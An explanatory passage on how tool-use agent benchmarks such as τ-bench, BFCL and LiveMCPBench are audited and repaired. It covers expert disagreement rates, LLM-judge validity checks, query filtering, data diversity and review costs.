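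They also tested the measure by replacing the arguments or answers in a known share of items with unsuitable ones, and the validity rate fell by almost the same share. That is reassuring, but the planted faults were obvious. The published prompt gives the judge the conversation and the calls but not the API list or the responses, so it could pass a plausible call to a function that doesn't exist, or a call about the Riverside library.

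One case study shows why validity and diversity need separate measures. It started with 225 conversations about tourist attractions and removed most of those about certain types, such as sport, which cut the diversity score from 0.72 to 0.48. Replacing words in the remaining requests, for instance turning "art attractions" into "sporting attractions", raised diversity to 0.65. But validity fell from 1.0 to 0.82, because a user who now wanted sport still got a reply about museums and concerts. Generating new conversations with GPT-4o-mini instead gave a diversity of 0.70 and a validity of 0.99.

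A diversity score can rise because the data are getting worse. When Wang and colleagues masked 90% of the words in each request and had a model fill the gaps, one measure of diversity rose from 9.8 to 25.0, but only 24% of the resulting answers still resembled real ones.

### When experts disagree with the benchmark

Even a sound query can produce a wrong score. In their July 2026 audit, Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one model on each of four benchmarks and had three experts review the runs. The experts disagreed with 92 of 496 verdicts, or 18.5%:

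| Benchmark | How it scores | Runs reviewed | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Final database and checks on the reply | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge with a list of claims | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Call structure and simulator state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

These rates measure wrong verdicts, not faulty queries. A verdict can be wrong because the stored answer is wrong or because the scoring rule misapplies a correct answer, and the audit doesn't separate the 92 by cause.

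The flight case from τ²-Bench, where the agent reported $708 and the reference answer was $1,628, involves both a crude text search and a wrong reference answer. The agent would still have failed if a careful LLM judge had replaced the text search, because the judge would have compared $708 with the same wrong total, so somebody had to correct the reference answer.

Vaghasiya and colleagues list this case under retail, although it is about flight reservations. One of these reservations, XEHM4B, also appears in the airline tasks that *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) corrected in the original τ-bench. The case is therefore probably an airline task, which makes it less clear what the retail figure covers. The two teams also found different faults, possibly because they looked at different versions of the task. Cuadron and colleagues decided that the reference answer upgraded the reservation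 to the wrong cabin, while Vaghasiya and colleagues reported that all five expected actions matched.

Other disagreements come from scoring alone. BFCL compares the whole state of its simulator with the expected state, so a difference in punctuation, or in a field the user never mentioned, can fail a run that did what the user wanted. In a group of 50 BFCL runs, 25 failed, 20 of them with state mismatches. Some of those mismatches were real mistakes by the model, but there is no count of them.

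Of the 11 disagreements on τ²-Bench, eight were successes that the benchmark had marked as failures, and three were failures it had marked as successes. In one of those three, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without making the returns. The database didn't change, and the benchmark passed the agent.

The experts may not always be right in cases like this. Cuadron and colleagues corrected a similar retail task in the opposite direction. In the reference answer, the agent returned a customer's items and then transferred the customer to a human over where the refund should go. Cuadron and colleagues removed the return because the agent should do nothing irreversible when it is handing a case over.

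LiveMCPBench's scores also ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% across 23 runs of the same setup. Their standard deviation was 5.4 points, compared with about 4.7 if each task independently had a 69% chance of success. The scores vary partly because a language model writes new scoring criteria for each task in each run. The benchmark uses its human-written steps only if the model fails to produce criteria. The model being tested also behaves differently each time, and the audit didn't separate the two effects.

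Vaghasiya and colleagues propose their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, so they have an interest in showing that the others are unreliable. Tool-Veritas checks facts with a program and uses an LLM judge only for qualities such as clarity. The judge cannot overrule a failed check. Experts agreed with 401 of the benchmark's 420 verdicts (95.5%), and in the other 19 cases it was stricter than they were. This supports the design, but the tasks and most of the models differed from those in the audit, so it doesn't show that Tool-Veritas would do better on the same tasks.

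### What happens to scores after repairs

Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every task in τ-bench's airline and retail sets by hand. They judged that 31 of 50 airline instructions and 53 of 115 retail instructions lacked detail. In one, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the benchmark accepts only one. They estimate that faults limited scores to about 70% for the airline tasks and 92% for the retail ones.

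The corrections change the expected actions in 24 airline tasks and 18 retail tasks in τ-bench. Many replace a wrong action, such as an "exchange" of an item for the identical item. Others add alternatives where the benchmark had accepted only one solution. Some of these additions probably made no difference, because τ-bench compares the final database with the expected one, and cancelling one order and changing another leaves the same records whichever is done first. An alternative matters when it leads to a different but equally acceptable state, such as a booking with three free bags instead of none.

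On the airline tasks, the repairs changed which model came first:

| Model | Original tasks | Repaired tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

The original scores were so close that their order meant little, but GPT-5's gain of almost 34 points is substantial. The repairs also added detail to the instructions, which may have made some tasks easier as well as fairer.

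Rankings don't always change this much. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line. They found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks (31%). Repairing these tasks raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents, but the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.958.

### The cost of checking

The audit took 89 annotator-hours, or about 10.8 minutes per run. At that rate, checking ToolBench's 125,000 training items would take 22,500 hours, which is more than 12 years of full-time work for one person.

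But reviewing a run requires more reading than reviewing a query. The experts read the request, every call and response, the changes to the data and the final answer. A query reviewer needs only the request, the API list and perhaps one set of reference calls. A query review also applies to every model tested later, while each new model's runs need a new review. The 22,500 hours therefore indicates the scale of the problem but isn't an estimate for reviewing queries. It is also based on the audit's pace, which was less than four minutes per expert per run if all three experts read every run.

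LLM judges are much cheaper. Wang and colleagues put the price of running all of SynAE's measures with GPT-5.4-mini at under $5 for a dataset of 200 to 260 items. That is at most 2.5 cents per item, or about $3,000 for 125,000 items. The validity check makes only a small part of the model calls. Long API lists would raise the price.

| Work | Cost |
|---|---|
| SynAE's measures, by Wang and colleagues | At most about 2.5 cents per item |
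| *Firefly*'s generation and filtering | $9 per accepted task |
| Expert review of a run, by Vaghasiya and colleagues | 10.8 minutes |
| Human review for *Beyond Function Calling* | About 38 minutes per candidate |
| Experts' corrections to *LiveMCP-101*'s plans | More than an hour per query |
| Writing, checking and documenting an *MCP-Atlas* task | 4.6 hours |

These figures cover different amounts of work, so they can't show which method is the best value. They also exclude the cost of unrepaired faults. Buchanan and colleagues found that, for the Terminal-Bench tasks that needed repairs, 28.8% of the tokens (units of text) in runs marked as failures went into work that the repaired benchmark accepts.

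### Do filters remove the hard queries?

Keeping only the queries that a model can solve should remove a larger share of the hard queries than of the easy ones. Suppose there are 60 easy queries and 40 hard ones, all valid, and the filtering model solves 95% of the easy queries and half of the hard ones. The benchmark would keep 57 easy and 20 hard queries, so the hard share would fall from 40% to 26%. The filtering model would also score nearly 100% on the remaining queries.

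StableToolBench's vote fits this pattern, since it removed more of the multi-tool queries, though many of those may have been impossible. *Firefly*'s audit gives more direct evidence that filters discard valid tasks, because reviewers approved 38% of the tasks its judge had rejected.

Keeping every unsolved query would also be a mistake, because some may be broken. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that several tasks no model had solved were broken. One asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests expected the output of Spark SQL, a different system. After the repairs, no task in the benchmark remained unsolved. Deleting the unsolved tasks would have removed problems that only needed fixing.

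A filter can also give the model some help. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, generate customer-service tasks from sequences of tools. A program first runs the reference calls, and a verifier model then attempts the task with hints. It sees the calls in shuffled order with some of the arguments hidden. For a library task, the hints might be:

```
get_opening_hours(branch=????, day="Thursday")
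find_book(title=????)
```

The verifier still has to work out the order and get missing values from the simulated user or other calls. But it can confirm that a task is possible even if it would have failed the task without help.

Keren and colleagues then make the tasks harder, for instance by having the simulated user speak less clearly or adding a fully booked flight as a decoy. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.82 and 0.94 on the original τ²-Bench domains and between 0.28 and 0.61 on the new tasks, so filtering out unsolvable tasks doesn't necessarily make a benchmark easy.

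However, if the user's request leaves out the day and the hint supplies "Thursday", the verifier may succeed where a model without hints couldn't. Low scores on the final tasks may then partly reflect information missing from the requests.

### Do filters remove empty answers?

None of these studies counts how many sound queries a rule discards by rejecting every empty response.

τ-bench's closest equivalent to an empty answer is a task where the correct outcome is to change nothing. Cuadron and colleagues found two airline tasks in which a customer complained about a delay but kept the flight. The reference answer gave compensation, although the airline's policy allowed none. A filter that required every task to change the database would have kept the faulty versions and rejected the corrected ones.

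The opposite mistake occurred in three other airline tasks, where the reference answer listed no actions although the agent should have cancelled, changed or booked a flight. An empty reference answer is therefore a reason to recheck the task, but not enough reason to reject it.

### Do filters make queries more alike?

Generated data tend to repeat familiar values. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, give the example of stock queries that mostly concern Apple. They took samples of 20 values for the same kind of parameter, such as a currency or a city, and measured how evenly the values spread across groups of similar ones. Their scores convert into an effective number of different groups, with a maximum of 20:

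| Source of the values | Effective number of groups |
|---|---:|
| A model asked repeatedly for a value | 4 to 5 |
| ToolACE | 11 |
| APIGen | 14 |
| Greenstein and colleagues' method | 20 |

The method generates several candidates with a model, removes invalid ones, and keeps those that add most to the diversity of the set. Its perfect score on this diversity measure is unsurprising because the method optimises for it, but it also did better on a measure it wasn't optimised for. The queries were also more varied in wording than BFCL's.

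More variety didn't noticeably reduce quality. The researchers labelled 100 queries from each of the three datasets without seeing which dataset they came from, and found similar rates of correctness. A model trained on their data scored 85.2% on part of BFCL, compared with 77.8% for ToolACE and 77.1% for APIGen. It was slightly worse at recognising requests that no function fits, scoring 92.9%, compared with 95.4% for ToolACE and 97.5% for APIGen.

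In queries that need several functions, choosing every argument for diversity produced too many unrealistic combinations. Arguments were therefore chosen this way for only one function in each query, and a model filled in the rest to fit.

This doesn't show that filtering caused the repetition in the other datasets, since the models that generated them may have overused familiar values from the start. An execution check could plausibly make the repetition worse, because a query about Apple is more likely to return data than one about an obscure company. Dataset builders would have to measure diversity before and after each filter to find out. Iskander and colleagues left diversity out of their criteria, so their experiment can't show whether filtering reduces it.

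### Combining the checks

Most of these weaknesses are easier to manage when each method does the part it is good at. A sensible order is:

1. **Rules.** A program compares each call with the API list.
2. **Execution.** The program runs the calls and rejects those that keep failing, but only marks empty results for a closer look.
3. **LLM judges.** A model checks feasibility, specificity and whether the responses answer the query, using extraction tasks where possible.
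4. **People.** Reviewers take the disputed items and a random sample of the rest.

Running the calls before judging the queries gives the judge evidence that the API list can't provide. If the calls cost money or change real data, it is better to judge the queries first and run calls only for those that pass.

Disputed items include those where two checks conflict, such as when a call returns data for a query the judge labeled infeasible. They also include empty results, since a person can check whether an empty result is the correct answer.

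The random sample should include both accepted and rejected items, because reviewing only accepted ones can't show how many sound queries the filters removed. Suppose a builder has 10,000 candidates, and people check 200 accepted and 200 rejected items. At the audit's pace, that would take 72 hours, compared with 1,800 for all 10,000. If ten of the 200 accepted items were faulty, the fault rate among all accepted items would probably be between about 3% and 9%. That range is precise enough to decide whether the filters need work, but it doesn't identify the faulty items outside the sample. If a benchmark has only a few hundred queries, people can check them all.

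Reviewers also need to form their judgments without being influenced by automatic labels. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a benchmark of how efficiently agents use tools, has three people solve each task independently before a final human review. In a separate protocol for checking its automatic labels, reviewers can't see those labels until they have finalized their own judgments. The protocol also excludes runs that the builders used to adjust their rules, and reports random samples separately from cases chosen to be difficult.

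Users keep finding faults after release. Terminal-Bench credits earlier work by the company Z.AI with contributing to 11 of its 28 repairs. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, said when it announced τ³-Bench that it had adopted fixes from outside audits, especially Amazon's, including corrections to wrong expected actions and ambiguous tasks. A Princeton University leaderboard instead drops the 24 of τ-bench's original airline tasks that have known problems, which leaves 26 and makes each task worth almost four points of a model's score.
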